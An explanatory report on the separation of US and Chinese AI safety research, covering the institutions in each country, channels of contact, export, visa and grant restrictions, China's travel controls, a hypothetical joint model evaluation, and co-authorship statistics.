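# The separation of AI research in the United States and China, and the risk that their safety communities misjudge each other

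## The two safety communities and what it means for them to misunderstand each other

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and each country has people whose job is to keep those models from doing serious harm. Some test whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Others study how an AI system might escape human control, or write the standards and policy papers that officials rely on. These researchers, evaluators, standards writers and policy experts make up each country's AI safety community. They focus mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

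In recent years the US and Chinese governments have made it harder for people, technology and money to move between the two countries. The United States has restricted advanced chips, investment and visas, and China has tightened control over technology and talent that might go abroad. Several researchers and former officials worry that the two countries' AI safety communities now have too little contact, that each will misjudge the other, and that the governments they advise will act on those mistakes.

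### Who works on AI safety in each country

In the United States, much AI safety research happens at the companies that build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities and well-funded nonprofits do much of the rest. ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *China's AI Safety Money Problem* puts Western philanthropic spending on AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. This funding lets a young researcher join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the US government nor any leading AI company cares about yet.

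The government's own testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can see what the models can do. Ideas also reach Washington less formally. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how policymakers came to believe that human-level AI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate for good, and concluded that they should slow Chinese progress by cutting off China's access to chips.

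In China the state is much more closely involved in the work. The largest institutions are government bodies or have government backing, and none of them focuses mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety program, but it also trains its own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does research and brings together much of Beijing's AI community. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the industry ministry, tests models and invites companies to register for its safety assessments. In February 2025 several of these institutions formed a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it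 mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the American and British institutes, showed few signs of testing models itself.

Chinese academics reach the government more directly than a foreigner might expect. Singer and colleagues describe them as main channels for policy ideas and say they often advise high-level leaders. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks with American think tanks. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

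Independent safety groups in China are few and poorly funded. Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the best known abroad. It tracks Chinese safety research, runs its own tests of models and brings foreign and Chinese experts together. ChinaTalk blames the shortage of groups on law and habit more than on indifference. Chinese charities work under Party leadership, donors favor health and education, and a 2016 law makes foreign funding hard to accept. Safety research has still grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety, and the group later reported that monthly output rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

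This difference in structure already leads to mistakes. An American who looks in China for independent nonprofits like those in San Francisco or Washington will find almost none, and may conclude that nobody there is worried about AI safety.

### How information crosses

Some contact takes the form of joint writing, which requires people to agree on what their terms mean. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, all helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

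People at conferences can learn news before it is official. At BAAI's annual meeting in June 2024, several Chinese panelists were receptive to the idea of a Chinese safety institute, eight months before the association's launch. Studying and working abroad builds a deeper understanding, but more slowly. Zhou Bowen, for example, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* quotes Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore, as saying that this movement of people "kept each side legible to the other". According to Li, when people stop moving between the two countries, the countries stop exchanging the research instincts, laboratory culture and informal knowledge that nobody puts into a paper.

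Models are also a source of information. Chinese companies publish the weights, or numerical parameters, of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used UK AISI's testing software in its own evaluations. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such tests about what a model can do, but very little about what precautions its makers took.

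Experts and officials from the two countries also hold talks. Diplomats call a meeting between officials Track 1, a meeting between private experts Track 2, and a mixture of the two Track 1.5. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Kimmel) cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua's CISS, lists their subjects: loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, the meaning of terms, and measures to build confidence. Officials have met far less often. They held one round of formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, then none for two years, until the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a new dialogue. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that such talks give Washington useful insight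 into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

### The claim as a chain

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) concisely states the fear about lost contact. In a passage quoted by the Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), it argues that leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing about safety "will understandably assume the worst", namely that their rival has given up on safety to win a race. This is plausible, but it combines several claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

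1. **Restrictions reduce contact.** Legal texts, visa records and counts of joint papers bear on this link. The effect of a rule can reach past its wording. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars trade and technology transfer, in March 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the list does not forbid non-commercial exchange, and expects a chilling effect anyway.
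2. **Less contact means poorer information.** This depends on the substitutes. Anyone can download a Chinese model or read Chinese standards in translation. Even so, the editors of the China AI Bulletin, a newsletter, say that discussions of international coordination frequently rest on an incomplete or outdated picture of work in China. Comparisons of published standards help to show how much a distant reader can learn from documents alone.
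3. **Poorer information produces wrong beliefs.** Surveys and interviews can establish what people believe, and a researcher can then set the answers against the facts. The beliefs need not be wrong, since a person who knows little may also be suitably unsure.
4. **Wrong beliefs change decisions.** Experiments are useful here, because an experimenter can alter what participants believe about a rival and watch what they choose. Outside the laboratory a government may have settled on its policy for other reasons and picked up the belief afterwards.
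5. **Those decisions raise the danger.** The evidence comes mostly from theory and from history, above all the Cold War. Xiao's worry belongs here: an AI system malfunctions, the other government takes the failure for an attack, and it responds in kind.

A steep fall in joint papers would therefore be good evidence for the first step in the chain but almost none for the last. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have only about a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). Lost contact might do damage in some other way, but a confident claim that it does so in this way needs strong evidence for every step.

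### Misunderstanding, distrust and conflict

A misunderstanding is a false belief that better information would correct, so an accurate low opinion of a rival is not one. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives an example. People who don't read Chinese sometimes assume that China has no discussion of AI risk, although the heads of its leading state-backed laboratories have spoken about it for years, often to purely Chinese audiences.

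Distrust is justified when it is based on what the other side has done. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed American territory, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis hotline. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese side did not connect the call. American officials therefore have good reason to doubt that Beijing would answer during an AI emergency.

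Two sides can understand each other perfectly and still have conflicting interests. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI development while preserving the American lead through measures that included blocking chip sales to China. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive consequences of such a plan along with its safety benefits. More seminars would not change that, because Chinese officials who object to the plan have understood it correctly.

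Misunderstanding, earned distrust and conflicting interests call for different remedies. Contact can clear up a misunderstanding. Verification or years of better conduct might reduce distrust that a government has earned, and a conflict of interests needs a bargain. In practice, the three are hard to separate. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their outputs, a practice known as distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing called the charge groundless. An outsider who has seen none of the evidence cannot tell how much of the dispute comes from error and how much from a real grievance.

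Each community can also misjudge the other by overestimating how much they agree. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, complains that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their worries, when its policymakers think more about political and social stability and consider runaway self-improvement distant. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the search for common ground can hide how far the Party's goals constrain Chinese scientists and firms. Experts who have spent years in cordial Track 2 meetings may be more prone to this error than skeptics who have never attended one.

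### What people get wrong, and how sure they are

Errors about capability persist even though they should be the easiest to correct, since people can measure models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model as roughly level with current American ones. CAISI's testers put it about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening, while an independent index showed the gap holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans keep believing China is about to catch up, whatever the benchmarks show, because they mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements. If Qian is right, better measurement alone won't correct these errors.

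Intentions are harder to check. China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a self-serving bid for profit, and an American could easily take this as contempt for AI risk in general. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst on Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, interprets it more narrowly. She thinks Beijing takes the risk seriously but rejects the premise that Chinese progress is the problem. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's release of open models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence. A social media account with ties to the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks may be another attempt to contain China. Second-order beliefs like this last one, about what the other side thinks and wants, are hard to change because an official who already takes "safety" as a code word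 for containment will interpret even a sincere American warning as another attempt at it.

Safety practice is the hardest to see from outside. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year. The two findings are compatible because the first counts models over five years and the second counts companies over one, but someone who reads only the first will get a very different idea of Chinese practice from someone who reads only the second. Neither figure includes tests that companies ran but didn't publish, and SemiAnalysis gave no American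 figure for comparison.

Openness can also mislead, because a country whose companies disclose accidents may look more reckless than one whose companies keep quiet. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a series of incidents with their AI agents, though no comprehensive federal rule requires it, and doubts that a Chinese laboratory would or could do the same. Chinese state media widely covered one of the American incidents.

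People can also be too confident in a belief, or not confident enough. They are calibrated when their confidence matches their record, so that about 80 percent of the things they call 80 percent likely turn out to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies release 100 models without publishing a safety test, and that they privately tested 40 of them. An analyst in Washington who is 95 percent sure, for each model, that nobody tested it will be right 60 times out of 100 and is badly overconfident. A colleague who has the same information but allows for unpublished tests, and so says "60 percent" each time, is perfectly calibrated.

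So poor information does not have to produce miscalibrated perception, meaning a belief held with more or less confidence than the evidence warrants. No one can check calibration on a single case, such as whether one cyberattack was deliberate, because a 60 percent belief fits either answer. The careful colleague still does not know which 40 models the companies tested, though someone with friends among the engineers might. When a decision depends on one model, a well-calibrated 60 percent is not much help, so lost contact can do harm even where nobody believes anything false.

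## The rules that limit contact between researchers

Neither the United States nor China has a general law against its researchers discussing AI safety with the other's. But each has rules on goods, money, travel and data, mostly written with weapons, chips and trade secrets in mind, that can affect researchers who want to do more than talk. As of early December 2026, some of these rules are in force and others are only proposals. The most important Chinese restriction is known from press reports citing anonymous sources.

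### What an American may share with a Chinese colleague

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical information or source code to a Chinese citizen in the same room, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. The rule binds universities as well as companies, but it doesn't apply to Chinese citizens who hold a US green card. The employer generally needs a license for know-how about making advanced chips, but not for most ordinary software.

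Much academic work falls outside the regulations. They do not cover information that anyone can obtain freely, such as a journal article, a talk at an open conference, or code and model weights posted online. They also exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. To qualify, researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A professor can therefore discuss unfinished work with a Chinese doctoral student, or with a colleague in Beijing over video, without a license. The exemption covers what the research produces, but not equipment, or confidential material that a company lends to the project.

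This exemption suits AI safety research poorly. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a pathogen may well think it wrong to publish the method. If the researcher withholds it, however, the exemption may no longer apply. Sharing the method with a Chinese colleague might still not require a license, but the university would have to check.

Tighter limits apply to organizations on the Entity List, including the Beijing institute BAAI. Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) explains that exporters need a license to deal with a listed organization, and that the listing amounts to an export ban where BIS presumes it will refuse the license. Published research falls outside the regulations, so an American can send BAAI a paper or a link to public code, but this exclusion doesn't cover unpublished tools.

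In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any foreign organization at least half owned by listed organizations. It then suspended the change for a year and, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), scheduled its return for November 10, 2026. Under this rule a university has to check who owns a Chinese partner as well as whether the partner is listed, and ownership is hard to trace from abroad.

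### Students, visitors and investors

The main visa restriction on Chinese researchers is Presidential Proclamation 10043, which took effect in June 2020. It keeps out Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The US government has not published a list of the institutions, so applicants can't be sure in advance whether the restriction applies to them.

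Far fewer Chinese and American students now study in each other's countries. Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from a peak of 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25, a drop of about 29 percent. The number of Americans studying in China fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, most of them undergraduates on short programs. The proclamation can explain only part of these declines, since no American visa rule stops US students from going to China. The pandemic came at the same time, Chinese universities improved, and many US-trained Chinese scientists left after the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against suspected technology theft.

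Limits on investment affect researchers less directly. Since January 2, 2025, the Treasury Department has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum businesses and required them to report others. In October 2026 it proposed extending the ban to all covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, however weak, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Publicly traded shares would stay exempt. The ban would fall mostly on private and venture investments and those that carry governance rights, the kinds that let American investors see how a Chinese company is run.

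The public can comment on the proposal until December 7, and National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that nothing changes until Treasury issues a final rule. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of the existing program, so the proposal would probably close a channel that few investors reported using.

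### The frozen ban on federally funded collaboration

A proposed rule, now on hold, would affect universities far more. On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget published *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*, a proposed rewrite of the rules for nearly all federal grants. Section 200.220 would bar grant recipients from spending federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would also cover travel and indirect costs (the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration).

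Covered countries include China and any other country that US law designates a foreign adversary. Covered entities include organizations that such a country owns or controls, those on certain federal lists, and those affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services. On a plain reading, this definition covers China's public universities and state-backed AI laboratories, but it might not cover a private company or a small independent group such as Concordia AI.

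Even scientists whom the proposed US rule would affect may find it hard to tell which institutions it covers. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist with federal grants, told China Daily in *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) that the proposal would not rule out the Chinese institutions in Kivelson's existing collaborations. That may be mistaken if they are public universities and state control is enough to make an institution a covered entity.

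The budget office modeled its proposed ban on the Wolf Amendment, which stops NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China, but the ban would also cover multilateral projects. An agency head could approve an exception by finding that an activity poses no national security risk and serves the national interest. Researchers could also continue such work with non-federal money. A separate provision, section 200.202(e), would direct agencies to favor domestic work and to accept a foreign element in a research grant only when it is justified, for example because it offers expertise or data that the United States lacks.

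The rule was supposed to start on October 1. It drew nearly 500,000 public comments according to Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, though Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) says only that there were at least 164,000. The Washington Post analyzed 50,000 of them and found that at least 88 percent opposed the rule. Congress then blocked the rule in a stopgap funding law, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). The law, which President Trump signed on September 2, prevents the budget office from finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11.

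What happens after that is unclear. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the budget office was preparing for another stopgap, lasting until March 31. But according to a campaign page for scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, none of the pending funding bills would renew the block. The government must still answer the comments before finishing the rule, and a lawsuit is likely.

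Individual agencies have meanwhile tried to adopt parts of the proposal. More than 100 organizations complained to Congress in November that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Education Department had proposed matching rules, and that NASA, the Energy Department and others had adopted parts of it. NSF, a major funder of American computer science, has since reversed course, as Van Deelen (2026) reported on November 17 in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. Research groups still want NSF to revise its existing security policies, as McKenzie (2026) reported on December 4 in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*. One of NSF's notices to researchers is headed *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, so a grantee has to check a Chinese partner whatever Congress does.

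### Access to chips and models

For several years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. BIS released an interim rule in mid-November 2026 to restrict this. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for any data center worldwide that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it binds both chip exporters and foreign data center operators, and can apply to chips that are already installed. BIS scheduled the rule to take effect on November 19. The next day, Mint quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that remote access "has been curtailed".

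The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Many safety experiments need far fewer. A team that rents 16 to test a finished model uses about 2 percent of the limit. But data centers must now check who ultimately owns their customers, and some may decide that a small Chinese client isn't worth the paperwork.

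The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. BIS now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open amusement. Seeing the agency reinterpret an old rule this way gives lawyers good reason to advise clients to stay well within the current ones.

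The same document repealed a January 2025 rule that restricted exports of model weights, among other things. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule required a license to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS never enforced it. The companies themselves do much of the daily work of keeping Chinese users away from closed American models. OpenAI does not serve China, and in July 2024 it began blocking traffic from there. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help the Chinese military or train rival systems.

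These bans leave the two safety communities with unequal access to each other's models. Americans can test China's open models for themselves, but a Chinese evaluator who wants to test the latest ChatGPT model must rely on what OpenAI publishes, find a partner abroad, or break the company's terms.

### China's restrictions

China's most important measure for researchers restricts foreign travel, and it is also the hardest to describe precisely. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities now require people on strategically important AI projects to get permission before they leave the country. The requirement covers top staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Beijing had already advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit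 the United States, because it worried about data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies hiring them away.

China's exit law has long let the authorities cite national security to stop citizens from leaving, so they would not have needed a new statute. But the report identifies no public list of projects or deadline for a decision. A DeepSeek engineer invited to a workshop in California may not know whether the rule applies until the employer says so.

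The travel rule restricts travel by senior people at leading laboratories, who know most about how their companies test models before release. Li Yaqi, the Singapore researcher who spoke to CNA, expects the opposite pattern, with elite researchers and founders continuing to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

The case of Manus suggests that moving a company abroad may not free its founders from Chinese control. Manus, a startup with Chinese roots that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. When Meta tried to buy it, Chinese authorities reviewed whether the deal broke investment rules and reportedly barred two of the company's founders from leaving China during the review. The government then blocked the sale. On July 1, 2026, new regulations tightened its oversight of Chinese investors' overseas deals, especially those involving technology, data and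 national security. Chinese founders now have a well-known reason to hesitate before sharing technical work with American companies, although none of this directly concerns safety research.

China's limits on sending data abroad are more predictable. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021, bind organizations that handle data in China. An organization must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", a category tied to national security and the economy, or ordinary personal information on more than a million people in a year. The regulator loosened the rules in March 2024, and data from academic cooperation can now leave without an assessment if it contains no personal information and nothing that the authorities have designated as important. Model test results would usually qualify, but records of real conversations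 between Chinese users and a chatbot might not.

### The case for the restrictions

American officials can cite actual thefts. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while building ties with Chinese companies. A few thousand pages of such material can save a competitor years of work. The military argument is that China's policy of fusing civilian and military research makes it hard to help a Chinese university without also helping the army. The budget office also defends its proposed ban on practical grounds, saying that a single standard for every agency would stop researchers from avoiding a restriction by moving costs from one grant to another.

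Beijing's reasons are much the same. It worries that Chinese companies will lose their secrets and best engineers to richer American competitors, which is reasonable given how much those competitors offer for AI talent.

To learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack, safety testers must try hard to make it do so, and the prompts that work best could also help an attacker. A government that wants to keep those prompts from a rival's military therefore has a legitimate reason to restrict some of the work that safety researchers would most like to share.

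The argument is much weaker for open university research. Kivelson accepts that the government should guard against theft and cyberattack, but calls the issue irrelevant to most campus science. Stanford forbids classified research and most proprietary research on campus, and its scientists publish their results. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told the budget office that the proposal gave no detailed reason why such a broad ban would make the country safer. It added that knowing less about Chinese science would harm US security in the long run. A ban on federally funded university collaboration would not have stopped Ding from taking confidential files from a company.

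Zhao Minghao and Chen Yutong, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, propose a middle course in a July 2026 paper. According to Chen's summary, they call for clearly defined boundaries and narrower areas of cooperation. For AI safety, this might mean sharing methods for measuring whether a model deceives its users, but not tests related to bioweapons. Clear limits would also help because uncertainty about what the rules allow can stop work that neither government objects to.

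### One joint test, step by step

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university and a team at a state-backed Beijing laboratory want to test whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks as reliably in Chinese as in English. Neither side can write convincing requests in both languages, so they need to work together.

An American researcher who wants to work with a Chinese laboratory first checks whether it is on the Entity List. If it isn't, most of what they need to share requires no license. If the laboratory is BAAI, which is on the list, the two can still hold calls, exchange published code and write a paper together. But without a license, the American can't send BAAI anything the export regulations cover, including ordinary unpublished software. The university's compliance office may refuse to approve a project with any listed partner, even a legal one, because willful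 export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and the office gains little if the project succeeds.

The next issue is funding. As of early December 2026, the government-wide ban is not in force, so a federal grant can pay for the work if the grant's terms allow it. If the ban takes effect, the American researcher would need an exception or private funding. Even a private grant might not be enough, because federal money for indirect costs may partly pay for the researcher's office and computers. A project that starts in January could become ineligible in March, so a cautious university could tell the researcher to wait, and some may already be doing so.

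The choice of model matters most. Each team can run its own copy of an open model, whether Chinese or American, but if the model is closed and American, the company's terms bar the Beijing team from using it. The American researcher could run both sets of requests and discuss the results with the Beijing team, but sharing a password would break the terms. The Beijing team would have to trust results that it couldn't reproduce.

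Computing is unlikely to be a legal obstacle. If the Beijing team rents 16 advanced chips in Singapore, it stays far below the limit in the November rule. The American might instead offer the university's own machines, and a job this small would be far below the limit there too. Many administrators would probably refuse to allow this, because giving a state-backed Chinese laboratory a remote login looks bad even when it is lawful.

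The teams then start work and exchange prompts every week. As long as they intend to publish everything, the exemption for fundamental research covers what they produce. Then one prompt gets the model to write a working attack on real industrial equipment. Publishing the prompt would be reckless, but withholding it may put it back under the export regulations, which also control some hacking tools. The American would be wise to stop sharing details until a lawyer has looked at them. The Beijing team can send back its scores and invented test questions under China's exemption for academic data, but it should leave out any logs from real users.

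Finally, the two researchers want to meet. No US law stops the American from flying to Beijing, though the university may require a blank laptop for the trip. The Chinese researcher needs a visa to visit the United States, which the 2020 proclamation may rule out, and may also need permission from the Chinese authorities if they consider the work strategically important. If they met in Singapore, the Chinese researcher wouldn't need a US visa but might still need that permission.

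The project would run into the fewest rules if the teams chose an open model, used their own computers and private money, met over video and published everything. They would learn a good deal about that model, but much less about the closed systems in either country or how the companies that build them decide when a model is safe to release.

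## What publication data show about joint AI research

Scientific papers list each author's workplace, so a large enough database can show how often researchers in the United States and China write together. These counts are the fullest record of contact between the two countries' researchers, and they bear on the first step in the argument, the claim that restrictions reduce contact. The number of joint AI papers grew for decades and was still growing slightly at last count. But joint papers are a small part of either country's research, and there are fewer of them than expected given the two countries' size. Researchers disagree about whether the two countries are separating, mostly because they measure different things.

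### Why the studies disagree

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers worldwide publish 2,500 AI papers in one year. Americans are authors on 1,000 of them, Chinese researchers on 100, and both on 20. Some years later, researchers worldwide publish 5,000 papers, with Americans on 1,500, Chinese researchers on 1,000, and both on 100.

If nationality made no difference to who works with whom, Chinese papers would have American authors as often as the world's papers do. In the early year, 40 percent of the world's papers have an American author, so 40 of the 100 Chinese papers would have one too. In the later year, the share is 30 percent, so 300 of the 1,000 Chinese papers would have one.

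| Measure | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 20 | 100 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 2% | 6.7% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 20% | 10% |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers by either country | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Joint papers as a share of the number expected by chance | 50% | 33% |

The number of joint AI papers by American and Chinese researchers has risen fivefold. These papers make up a much larger share of American AI papers than before, but a smaller share of Chinese ones. Collaboration between the two countries has also fallen further below the level expected by chance.

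Studies of joint research differ in what they measure. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 3 percent more joint US-China AI papers in 2021 than in 2020. Japanese government analysts had found that joint papers in all fields fell 5 percent in 2021, so AI was holding up better than science as a whole. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, divided the number of joint papers by the number with an author in either country. They found that, across all the sciences, the two countries grew closer quickly for decades but recently began to move apart. In *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025), the yearly number of joint papers looks flat, but that count combines the United States, China and the European Union, so a rise elsewhere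 could offset a fall between two of them.

### Fewer joint papers than chance would produce

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, made the most careful comparison with chance. They used about 1.99 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, a free database of scientific publications, and another 1.24 million papers outside AI that cited them. For each year they built two networks of countries, one linking each pair by the number of papers their researchers wrote together and the other by the number of citations between their papers.

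Raw counts would have favored big countries. In 2021, for example, researchers in Italy and France wrote 198 AI papers together, about 5 percent of Italy's international joint work. Researchers in Tunisia and France wrote only 52, but these made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's.

To allow for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, but is otherwise matched with partners at random. Averaging the 500 networks gives an expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries. The researchers then calculated a z-score:

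z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the pair's number of joint papers varies across the random networks. If the expected number were 100 and the standard deviation 50, a pair with 220 joint papers would have a z-score of 2.4 and a pair with 50 would have −1. Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

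By this standard, the United States has significant ties with 46 countries in the Americas, Europe, Africa and Asia. China has such ties with only 17, mostly neighbors or countries with long historical connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China have a similar number of international joint papers, so China's are concentrated among fewer partners.

Since 2008, China and the United States have written more AI papers together, and cited each other more, than any other pair of countries. Both numbers rose steadily from the 1990s, but the numbers expected from random networks were higher and rose faster. The tie between the two countries is therefore not statistically significant, and the z-scores for joint papers and for citations fell between 2000 and 2021. Two other methods of building the random networks also showed the countries diverging.

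Gallo and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are holding back from working together. That is possible, but large research countries may fall below a random baseline for collaboration simply because so many smaller countries seek them out as partners. The gap between China and the United States began to widen in the early 2000s, long before most of today's restrictions. Europe's largest producers of AI research have been diverging too, even though their countries get on well and their researchers are free to work together. Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with smaller neighbors but not with one another.

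The data end in 2021, before BAAI's listing and China's reported travel rule, so they can show a long-term trend but not the effect of the newest restrictions.

Other countries may make up for some of the lost contact. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both China and the United States, so an American and a Chinese researcher who have never worked together may share a co-author in one of those countries. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland did the reverse. A shared co-author can pass on news only secondhand, and may not know what either side most wants to learn.

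### Newer counts

The magazine WIRED counted papers with authors in both the United States and China at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The number rose from 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 to 141 of 5,290 in 2025, but the share fell from 3.0 percent to 2.7 percent.

Neither change means much by itself. If the true share had been the same in both years, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three. The figures rule out a sudden collapse at this conference between 2024 and 2025, and they show that joint work is a small share of papers even at a meeting where researchers from both countries publish heavily.

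Later NeurIPS counts may be harder to interpret. In spring 2026 a Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviewing told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers that year. They feared that people in China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. If they stay away, the number of joint papers at NeurIPS could fall even if the same people keep working together and publish elsewhere.

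*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. From 2020 onward, the United States and China were still the largest pair, with about 12.4 percent of all international collaboration. WIRED's 3 percent is not directly comparable because it is a share of all papers, including those from a single country. Between 31 and 40 percent of recent papers on computer vision, language and web search had authors in more than one country, so 12.4 percent of international work is roughly 4 or 5 percent of all work.

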